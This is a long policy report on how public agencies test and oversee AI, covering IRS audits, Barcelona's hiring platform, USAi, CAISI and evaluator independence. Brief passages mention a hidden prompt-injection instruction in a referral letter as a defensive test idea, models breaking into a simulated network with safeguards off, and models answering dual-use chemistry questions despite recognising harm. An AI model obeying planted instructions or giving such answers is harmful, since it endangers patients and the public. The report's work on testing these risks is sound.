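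The researchers had to estimate race from names and places, so their result is a range. Suppose taxpayers fall into two equal groups, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and the IRS audits 1.5% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of others. The researchers would see audit rates of 1.3% in the first group and 0.7% in the second. If they counted each person in the first group as 80% Black and each in the second as 20% Black, they would calculate audit rates of 1.18% for Black taxpayers and 0.82% for others. The estimated ratio would be 1.4 instead of the true 3, because each estimated rate includes audits of both Black and other taxpayers.

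They could instead draw a line through the two groups and extend it to groups that are 0% and 100% Black. In this example the line gives the correct ratio, but the result would be too high if the IRS also audited people of every race more often in mostly Black areas. Under certain assumptions, the first method gives a lower limit and the second an upper one.

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit the IRS pays to low-income workers. These audits are cheap, taking an average of five hours to close according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, while audits of very high incomes are far more complex.

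Elzayn and colleagues also used random audit results to simulate other ways of choosing returns. Targeting the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The disparity tended to grow when selection was designed to minimise "no-change" audits, which leave the tax bill unchanged, or focused on wrongly claimed credits. TIGTA describes the no-change rate as a key measure of how well the IRS selects returns, so a selection system could score well on the agency's own measure while producing the disparity.

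The study concerns an older selection system, so it provides no direct evidence about frontier models, but it did have consequences at the IRS. Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told senators in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits. In September he said the IRS would substantially reduce its postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits. Repeating the study on later tax years would show whether the disparity shrank.

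### Evidence that agencies ignored

Werfel acted on the evidence, but other agencies have had proof of a failing system and kept using it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated supposed welfare overpayments by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those without work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Tribunal members later set aside debts calculated this way, but officials continued the scheme despite the rulings.

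The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received. In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

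Neither agency used anything like a frontier model. Both already had people whose job was to say whether decisions were lawful, so neither needed a better test, but those in charge disregarded what these people said. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing how many AI-assisted decisions tribunals overturn and committing in advance to suspend the system if that number reaches a set limit.

### How tax agencies use and check generative AI

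The IRS uses generative AI mostly to support its staff. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* lists a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the Internal Revenue Manual, the agency's rulebook, and tools that rewrite old computer code using models such as Meta's Llama. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that the agency was also bringing in Salesforce's Agentforce software to search and summarise cases for its lawyers, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers with disputes.

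The IRS's use of AI of all kinds has grown quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in June 2025, up from ten in the agency's first list in August 2022, although part of the increase came from listing older tools late. By September 2026, TIGTA was reporting hundreds of uses, some without a risk assessment (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). The agency's chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of a workforce that shrank by more than a quarter in 2025 (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

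In February 2026 the IRS told its staff not to enter sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools or use the technology to make binding determinations (TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026)). Both rules are sensible, but the first could also prevent the most useful test, which would give a model real returns from completed random audits. A tool probably couldn't summarise appeals without sensitive data, so the IRS may treat systems on its own platforms differently.

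The manual chatbot would be much easier to test because the right answers are in the manual. Experienced employees could write 300 questions with agreed answers, including some that the manual doesn't settle, and count how often the chatbot gives a wrong rule or invents one. None of the IRS audits discussed here reports such a test.

TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined the IRS chat services for people with overdue taxes or missing returns. Taxpayers start with a chatbot that gives preprogrammed answers, and can then move to a live chat with an employee. The IRS made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without having assessed the accuracy of either the chatbot or the live chat. When TIGTA's inspectors tried the chatbot, they found 29 responses with too little information and 44 keywords or questions that it did not recognise or answer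 adequately.

The performance data were also poor. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. TIGTA calculated that 54% of live chats in 2023 and 2024 went unresolved, but that figure includes people who left before an employee answered. Excluding them, employees resolved about 58% of chats. Even that figure is a weak measure of accuracy, because the IRS counts a chat as resolved when the employee refers the taxpayer to another office, and nobody checks whether the advice was right.

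The IRS has more experience testing the AI that helps it choose which tax returns to audit. This AI learns patterns in returns and isn't a language model. Before introducing these models, the IRS ran pilots with random samples and tried the models on past audits. One pilot showed that a new model would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but also lead to more audits that end in no change. The agency had not decided whether to use the model when TIGTA reported in May 2025. But the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether models already in use did better than the methods they replaced.

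Documentation is another weakness. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a TIGTA review of five high-impact uses, only one of which had documents setting out how the IRS tested its data. Managers said their staff had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The staff may well have done the checks, but outsiders can't verify or repeat them without a written record. The IRS agreed to improve and promised to complete its impact assessments for deployed high-impact uses by November 2026.

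The Australian National Audit Office found similar gaps in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), and judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective". About three-quarters of the AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. These audits examine whether agencies follow good procedures, and none provides an error rate for a frontier model. There are very few published evaluations of frontier models on tax and benefits work.

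### An outside audit of a public employment agency

An audit in Barcelona shows how much auditors can learn from an agency's records without the supplier's help. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, run them on TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. TalentClue is a commercial recruitment search platform, not a frontier model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

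The agency provided records of candidates' sex, age, origin and education, the type of job, and how far each candidate got. It could not provide the platform's matching and ranking rules, because the supplier had not shared them. Eticas, an AI auditing company, did the work with European Union research funding, whose terms limited the work to bias and fairness.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An audit that compared only these figures would have missed the problem in the shortlists.

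| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and two rows fall below it. Minimum salaries were also €1,147 lower on average in the vacancies matched to women, and a gap remained within 15 of the 20 sectors. Over the five years, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, but both rates fell too.

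The audit can't establish what caused these differences. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the candidates, the platform and the analysts could all have contributed. The data didn't include skills or work experience, so the audit can't show how many women were left off shortlists they were qualified for. The parity in hiring is also less certain than it looks, because the agency didn't systematically collect results from employers.

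Some findings about small groups need caution. None of the 285 records for non-binary candidates led to a referral to an employer, but referrals were so rare that there was about a 23% chance of seeing none even at the rate for Spanish candidates. The paper also gives a referral rate of 0.077% for a group of 242 candidates from outside the European Union. One referral in a group that size would be 0.4%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Candidates aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, are missing from the data, possibly because the service excluded them or someone removed their records.

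Barcelona Activa also kept no record of the analysts' search terms or of the people the platform left out of its results. As with the flagged claims, the agency could examine the candidates it saw but not those it missed. Saving each search and a random sample of the excluded profiles would have helped separate the analysts' choices from the platform's, even if the supplier still kept its ranking rules secret.

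### Confidentiality, evasion and slow results

Tax agencies would find it harder to give outsiders this kind of access. American law prohibits the IRS from disclosing tax account information to unauthorised people, who would include most independent researchers and the developer of a frontier model. The disparity study avoided this problem because the Treasury took part and the data were anonymised. Removing names would do less to protect the people in case files, where a description of a family business may identify its owner. An agency could let approved researchers work on its own computers and take away only totals and error rates.

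Agencies also worry that disclosure could teach people how to cheat. TIGTA blacked out parts of its report on audit selection, and 65 of the IRS's 126 AI uses were too sensitive for the public list or exempt as research. In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs refused to confirm or deny that it held information about using generative AI to check tax credits for research and development, arguing that an answer could harm tax collection. In August 2025 a tribunal ordered it to answer, partly because the secrecy was damaging taxpayers' trust.

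The risk depends on what the agency publishes. If it revealed that its model ignores claims below £2,000, cheats would claim just under that amount. Knowing that the model catches 30% of all errors would help them much less, though a figure that low might encourage some people to cheat. The error rate of a chatbot that explains the rules would not help them at all.

Slow results are harder to avoid. Larger-business audits that the IRS closed in the 2023 financial year had taken more than a year on average. TIGTA could not get results for large partnerships chosen for audit with AI because those audits were still open. Judging the selection only by the audits that finish early would make it look worse than it was, because audits that change nothing tend to close sooner. The disparity study first appeared in 2023, nine years after the tax year it examined. A tax agency would probably have replaced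 today's frontier models several times before it had comparable results for them.

An agency could shorten the wait by testing each new model on closed cases, ideally returns from finished random audits. The returns are confidential, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The agency would have to apply the tax law for each return's year and keep adding new cases as the rules changed. The IRS may struggle to do this. Its officials told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits and therefore fewer known outcomes.

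## Skills, access and shared testing centres

To test a model on closed cases, an agency needs a test designer and experienced caseworkers. Suppose a benefits agency wants to see how well a new model summarises 500 finished claims. Before anyone runs the model, the test designer has to choose the claims, define a serious error and decide how many errors would rule the model out. The caseworkers then compare the summaries with the files. Ideally two of them read each summary, because people who know the rules well can still disagree about which facts were decisive.

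The agency also needs enough control over the model to test it. The claims contain incomes and medical histories, so the test has to run in a secure environment approved for such data. The supplier has to keep the model version unchanged until the test ends, or the results will mix different versions. When a summary is wrong, the testers need logs of what the model received, because the document search may have missed a page.

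### What a test costs

Running the model is often the cheapest part of an evaluation. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports a total cost of $5.35 for 16,564 requests to eight models, most of them small. Those requests averaged fewer than 600 tokens each, while a long claim file might take 20,000, so the benefits agency's 500 files would come to ten million tokens. At the rate the researchers paid for Claude Haiku 4.5, their most expensive model per token, that would cost about $21, or $210 for a frontier model at ten times the price. If two caseworkers each spent 20 minutes on every summary, at $60 an hour, their work would cost $20,000.

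Agents cost more to test because they take many steps to finish a task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by agents at tasks such as coding and customer service, or just under $2 an attempt. Some tests cost much more. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a software benchmark on which one run through all the tasks cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. Running every task six times, as the Google team did to measure consistency, would cost over $13,000.

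*EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents analyse recordings of brain activity, estimates that a full run costs between $15 and about $2,400, depending on the model. These are small sums for a national agency, and a test can save money by showing that a cheaper model is good enough. In this one, the most expensive model scored 0.46 overall, while one that cost $94 to run scored 0.53.

### The shortage of people

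Skilled staff are harder to get than computing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that officials had trouble getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and struggled to understand AI costs. The review covered the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). These are some of the largest buyers in the federal government, and GSA buys on behalf of the others. The agencies also didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from earlier purchases, so one could repeat another's mistake.

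Local governments have even fewer resources. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, and employees in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask suppliers. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up. A procurement specialist said she would not be doing her job if she couldn't protect her city from the risks of AI.

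Even a city with a good test might not have been able to use it before committing to a product, because cities had to sign a contract before they could try anything the supplier kept behind a paywall. Some employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. Staff could often buy cheap tools below a spending limit without competitive bidding or a negotiated contract, and in some cities without telling the technology department. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Spending limits are a poor way to control purchases of AI tools, because a $5 chatbot can give wrong advice to as many residents as an expensive one.

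Some cities were already adapting when the interviews ended in June 2024. Three of the seven had set up a separate review for AI, which can catch free tools that the purchasing department never sees. The sample leaned towards large cities, so Johnson and colleagues may have understated the shortage in small ones. The GovAI Coalition has since grown to more than 600 public bodies, which gives small cities somewhere to ask for help. However, its FactSheets can't replace a test, as Kuehnert and colleagues concluded.

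### Three ways to organise testing

Public bodies could each test for themselves, rely on one central body, or use outside testers who follow common methods.

| | Each agency tests for itself | One central body tests for all | Accredited outsiders use common methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does well | Uses real cases with known outcomes | Gathers scarce experts and can negotiate access to unreleased models | Adds testing capacity and makes results comparable |
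| Main weakness | Agencies repeat each other's work or do none | Testers know little about each agency's work | Testers may depend on suppliers for business |
| Who suffers from a bad test | One agency | Every agency | The agencies that rely on that tester |
| Security | Each agency protects its own data | One site holds material that many people would like to steal | Several sites need protection |

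Duplicated testing can take a lot of staff time. If 25 agencies each spent 333 hours on a test like the benefits agency's, they would use more than 8,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year. This would be wasteful if they were all testing whether a model can summarise a meeting, but much less so if one were testing benefit claims and another patent applications, because a good result on claims is weak evidence of how a model will handle patents. Some repetition is also useful, since a second team may find an error in the first team's method.

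Tillipman writes that agencies lack the expertise, test environments and threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves. FedRAMP gave agencies a common baseline for cloud security, so each buyer didn't have to repeat the analysis. She proposes a published method and accredited outside assessors, with CAISI in charge of the standards and the National Security Agency supplying classified details in a confidential annex.

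She thinks the strongest objection to a central tester is that early access to every frontier model would give one institution too much power and make it a target for capture and security breaches. Sharing the work among several assessors deals well with the concentration of power but less well with the security risk, because more people at more sites would handle unreleased models and secret test questions. It could also move the risk of capture to the assessors, who would have a reason to be lenient if suppliers could choose and pay them. The government could avoid much of this by assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund.

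Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing for the role. Her proposal also suits cyber capabilities better than casework. An outside assessor can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but needs a caseworker to judge whether a summary left out the decisive fact. For office work, agencies would have to supply the cases and the people to grade the results, while the assessor would supply the method and check that the agencies followed it. The Pentagon has long tested weapons in a similar way, with the armed services running tests that an independent office reviews.

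CAISI already has one joint project with an outside company, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem developed with Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and Scale withheld them from developers so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Roughly 30 frontier models were tested. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even after recognising that a question might have a harmful use.

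The government chose the subject of DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with Scale. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company, which would profit from further orders, could repeat the exercise in any domain officials cared about. A benchmark for benefits or tax work would so be possible if an agency asked for one and provided the experts. It might take a while, because DualChem came out 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025.

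### USAi, the shared federal platform

USAi, which GSA launched in August 2025, is the closest thing American agencies have to a shared testing centre. It gives them a chatbot and an API that connect to models from several developers. Its console lets them compare models with standard tests, write their own tests and track costs, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). The benefits agency could run its 500 claims through several companies' models without arranging separate secure access to each, but it would still have to supply the caseworkers and the known outcomes.

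GSA checks each model before listing it. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reports that the checks cover safety (such as whether the model produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how well it resists deliberate attempts to make it fail, known as red-teaming. Agency administrators can see GSA's evaluations. These checks can rule out an obviously unsuitable model, but none appears to use an agency's real casework.

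GSA's USAi also tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores, according to David Shive, GSA's chief information officer (FedScoop, *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*, 2025). He said the scoring draws on NIST controls and commercial tools, but gave no formula. A bias score could measure political slant or worse answers for some groups, and a model might do well on one and badly on the other. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a GSA spokesman did not respond when reporters asked in March 2026 what its evaluation rubric would look like and whether it would publish the assessments. Without knowing the method, an agency can't tell whether a low score is relevant to the people it serves.

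Each agency gets its own copy of the platform and its own usage records. Shive said GSA deliberately keeps itself out of other agencies' records. This protects confidential work, but it also means nobody automatically sees when the same error appears in several departments. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in February 2026 that GSA still looks at which tools each agency adopts, what it uses them for, how many people use them, and how they affect its mission.

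Whitman also promised to publish the results of the first six months. "Fundamentally, we owe the public some transparency," he said, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). No such report seems to have come out by early December 2026, and USAi's *Partnerships* page shows no evaluation results. Officials have disclosed some facts about use. More than 25 agencies were on the platform by June, with another 16 due by year's end, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). Whitman told MeriTalk (2026) that the data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users. GSA has also used five weeks of logs, a survey and six interviews to study how its own staff used its internal chatbot. Like the Pentagon's user counts, this information doesn't show how often the models make mistakes.

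Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, reports that the free trial is over and agencies will pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. The usage cost of a modest test should be low, but the unknown platform fee could put off the small agencies that most need shared facilities. Charging also gives GSA a reason to keep customers happy with USAi. But GSA offers models from competing developers, so it has little to lose by reporting that one of them performs badly.

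GSA's long-term plans for USAi have been uncertain. Shortly after the launch, Whitman described support for USAi as "for the immediate term" and said he expected the market to take over, according to FedScoop. GSA now presents USAi as a shared service that handles purchasing and testing for everyone. An agency that writes its own tests in the console would still be wise to keep copies of them elsewhere.

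### The agreement with CAISI

GSA gained an expert partner for its testing in March 2026, when it signed an agreement with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to assess performance, security and functionality in agencies' actual work. The two bodies also planned guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA's own announcement also lists help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on tests in federal workflows, and checklists that other agencies could use.

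This division of labour is sensible because CAISI knows how to design a test and GSA can reach the agencies with real tasks. But nine months later, neither body appears to have published a joint evaluation of a model on federal work, or the promised checklists. They may have shared results privately, since agency administrators can see some evaluations inside USAi. NIST has published a review of current practices and challenges in monitoring deployed AI, but officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause public reporting on its model assessments, a decision discussed in the next section.

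A separate NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, might help. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. It would help agencies most if those areas included ordinary public work, such as using a rulebook to answer questions about benefits.

### What state evaluators can and can't do for buyers

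Specialised state evaluators can run tests that almost no buyer could. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. A hospital could not have run this test, which required a purpose-built network and models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

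The hospital should take the result seriously when deciding what an agent may do on its network. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would leave a blood thinner out of a patient summary, or whether a tax office's chatbot would invent a deduction. The institute doesn't test fitness for such tasks, so "tested by the institute" isn't a general seal of approval. Raconteur adds that the institute also gives organisations no guidance on how to deploy a model safely.

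### How findings could pass both ways

Buyers and state institutes could each supply what the other lacks. Suppose the benefits agency finds that a model omits a claimant's disability from one summary in 50. It could send an institute an invented claim that reproduces the error. The institute could test variations of the claim on several models and discover, for example, that the models tend to miss facts near the end of long files. It could then tell the developers and warn other agencies to check their own long files.

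An institute that found a new form of prompt injection could also send buyers a harmless example to try on their own systems. Hospitals, for example, could see whether a hidden instruction in a referral letter changed the output of their scribe or chatbot. The AI Airlock's results suggest that laboratory findings sometimes don't hold in ordinary use, and the institute would learn from these tests whether its own finding did.

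The United States has the beginnings of such a channel. *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* (Smith, 2026) reports that GSA now tries new technology in pilots and then passes the results to standards bodies, reversing the order agencies followed for years. GSA's agreement with CAISI gives it a natural partner for AI. But neither arrangement, as the agencies describe them, includes a regular route for an agency to report a model's failure and get an answer. Britain doesn't seem to have such a route between the NHS and the AI Security Institute either, though both belong to the same government.

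Confidential records are an obstacle, but they may become less of one. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI is working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods prove practical, an institute could measure a model's error rate on real claims without seeing the claims. Until then, agencies can send the institute invented cases.

### Smaller states and poorer countries

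A ministry in a small or poor country can buy the same models as the Pentagon, but it has far fewer people to test them and little chance of getting early access. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Most of these systems are not frontier models, and the count excludes unpublished audits, but the gap is too large for either fact to explain.

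Test results from richer countries may not apply in poorer ones. Three Indian studies found that commercial face and speech recognition services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. An AI scribe built on a frontier model could have the same problem with speech, so a hospital in Nairobi would learn little from a test on recordings of doctors in Seattle. State institutes provide little of the local testing needed. Of the 11 members of their international network, only Kenya and Singapore are in the regions the paper covers, and the institutes focus on the risks of frontier models rather than on systems already in use.

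Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is funding rather than skill. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion, of which less than half of one percent, or at most $21 million, is for oversight and governance. A tenth of that oversight money would pay for about 100 tests like the benefits agency's. They want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the AI systems they fund, and expect testers to appear once someone pays for the work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard both work for Eticas, the auditing company, which would gain from this rule. American agencies' experience also suggests that money alone doesn't produce experts quickly.

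Still, funders could set conditions that solve problems a larger budget can't. Amnesty International tried to audit a system used by the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it. Eticas got access to a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm, and found that it in practice detected poverty. The audit report, delivered in March 2020, was never released. Before a government signs a contract with a supplier, a lender could require auditor access and publication of the audit report as conditions of the loan.

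Countries could also pool the work. Health ministries that share a language could record a common set of simulated consultations, have their own clinicians mark the notes, and publish the results by product and version. Tax and benefits agencies would find this harder because their rules differ, but they could share software and test designs and write their own cases.

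## Independence, political pressure and reliance on suppliers

Eticas had enough skill and access to audit a system that scored millions of children, yet the public never saw the report it delivered in 2020. An evaluator also needs independence, because people who dislike a finding may be able to change it or keep it private. Without it, a public buyer risks capture, where an evaluator serves the interests of those it evaluates, or of its own superiors, instead of the public. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, for example if a hospital's evaluation team notices that its reports on time saved win praise while its reports on errors lead to long meetings with lawyers.

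### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator needs to be financially independent of the company whose model it tests, and able to reach a finding without relying on what that company chooses to disclose. It also needs to be independent of its own institution's wish to see a project succeed. A hospital's digital team may lack this independence if its managers have promised savings from an AI scribe. Finally, the evaluator needs to be free from political direction, so that a minister can't decide what it tests or publishes.

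The ratings below are judgements about a typical body of each kind, and individual bodies differ.

| Evaluator | Developer's money | Developer's information | Institution's wish to succeed | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing office | Medium: it pays the supplier, but may rely on discounts | Low: it sees what the contract makes the supplier disclose | Low: it chose the product | Low: it carries out ministers' policies |
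| In-house researchers | Medium: the institution pays them, but suppliers may support their studies | Medium: they have real cases and outcomes, but not the developer's records | Low to medium: their managers may have promised results | Low to medium: ministers can put pressure on their employer |
| Audit bodies | High: they live on public money | Medium: they can usually demand the agency's records, but not the developer's | High: they had no part in the project | Medium to high: much depends on who can dismiss the head or cut the budget |
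| State institutes | High: they live on public money | Low to medium: they can test released models, but need consent for early access | Medium: they don't run the service, but their department may promote AI | Low to medium: they sit inside a government department |
| Auditors paid by developers | Low: the developer can decline to rehire them | Low to medium: they may see a great deal, but the developer decides what | High: they have no public project to defend | Medium: no minister employs them, but their clients may want to please the government |

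Audit bodies do best overall, but they usually arrive late and don't do the work the model helps with. In-house researchers have the cases and the colleagues who can judge them. An agency could therefore let its own researchers measure the errors and give an audit body the power to check the method and publish the result.

### Discounts, switching costs and shared staff

In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then offered its Gemini package for 47 cents. These deals saved public money and let agencies try several models. But an agency that pays $1 can't gain much by withholding payment, and it is in a weak position to ask for extra logs or a special test environment. At this price, officials also have little reason to compare models carefully before they start using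 one.

The main expense may come after the introductory year. If an agency with 50,000 staff then had to pay $20 per person a month, its bill would be $12 million a year. By that time, staff would have built their habits, prompts and agents around the product. If the Pentagon had to move its 100,000 Gemini agents to another model, and each took two hours including checks, the work would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 100 people. Many of those agents are probably idle, which would reduce the total, but staff would first have to identify them.

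An agency that can't easily stop using a product has a reason to avoid bad news about it. It may also have a reason to look for bad news and keep it private, since the supplier might offer a better renewal price in return for silence about a high error rate. In both cases, other buyers don't learn about the product's faults from the agency.

Joint announcements create a different kind of tie. In July 2025, the British government and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in public services and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. The information helps the institute, but a minister who has appeared publicly with a company's chief executive may not welcome a critical report on its model. The hospital that led the NHS's largest study of an AI scribe had a closer relationship with the scribe's maker, which it describes as a partner.

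People also move between public bodies and technology companies. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Public bodies need such people because few others know how a frontier model is trained, and none of these ties is known to have altered a published finding. But an official who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to embarrass it, so agencies should at least make staff declare such interests and keep them away from tests of a former or likely future employer.

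Competition between suppliers reduces all of these risks. An agency that uses USAi to reach several companies' models can publish a bad result about one and switch to another, and rival companies have good reason to publicize the result. Competition helps most before staff have built their work around one product, and less when all the models come through the same intermediary. For example, a hospital whose scribe company replaces one language model with another still depends on that company for its logs.

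### The buyer's own stake

A buyer that has no obligations to its suppliers may still want its project to look good. The Veterans Affairs inspectors, whose reports on clinical chatbots exposed the gaps in incident reporting, traced some of those gaps to this kind of pressure. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* quotes their conclusion that leaders' "emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions". The leaders had put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical", and the department had acted faster on the White House budget office's instruction to cut bureaucracy than on its instruction to manage the risks.

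The leaders were reasonably concerned about delay. Clinicians who can't get an approved chatbot may paste patients' details into a private one. But an instruction to remove barriers doesn't help officials tell a pointless form from a useful test, and the test is usually easier to drop because nobody misses its results.

Adoption targets have a similar effect. Suppose a manager has to get 80% of staff using a chatbot by the end of the year. A study showing that the chatbot is unreliable for half of their tasks would make the target harder to reach, even though it would help the agency use the tool well. The manager could instead report the number of users, as the Pentagon has done repeatedly. A better target would combine use with a measured error rate, so that the manager had to find out how often the chatbot was wrong.

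### Why audit bodies published so much of the damaging evidence

Audit bodies have reported many of the worst problems with AI in public services. Ontario's auditor general revealed errors in the AI scribes the province had approved, and American inspectors exposed weak oversight of AI at Veterans Affairs and the IRS. These auditors and inspectors had not chosen the tools, and publishing criticism is part of their job.

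However, these audit bodies did little of the measuring themselves. The Ontario auditor contributed mainly by publishing results that the purchasing agency already had, and the Veterans Affairs inspectors had to use an error rate from a published study. Audit bodies can report that a measurement is missing, but they can't recover data that nobody collected.

In-house researchers have also published unwelcome results. Examples include Veterans Affairs physicians' comparison of scribes with clinicians, the Great Ormond Street unit's work on clinical letters, and a study of racial disparities in tax audits that Treasury economists helped with. Employees can therefore produce credible criticism, particularly when they work with outside academics or publish in a journal independent of the agency.

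The auditors' record also exaggerates how badly public AI projects go, because audit bodies tend to pick programmes that look risky and a finding that everything worked rarely makes the news. Audit bodies are exposed to political pressure too. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the one at Veterans Affairs, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated no one. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office issued its first warning about the chatbots a year after the dismissals. The warning is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know whether a more secure inspector general would have acted sooner.

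### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Political pressure can also fall on a developer, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude. Anthropic, one of four developers with a Pentagon contract, had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeals court opinion. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, with no exceptions set by the supplier.

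In January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", a label that allows the department to exclude a product on national security grounds. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The government also ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. Tillipman wrote in June that a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the wider ban.

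Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she also pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. She thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company would sabotage its own software.

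In the other case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that further integration of Claude into its systems, by the department or its contractors, presented a risk covered by a 2018 procurement security law.

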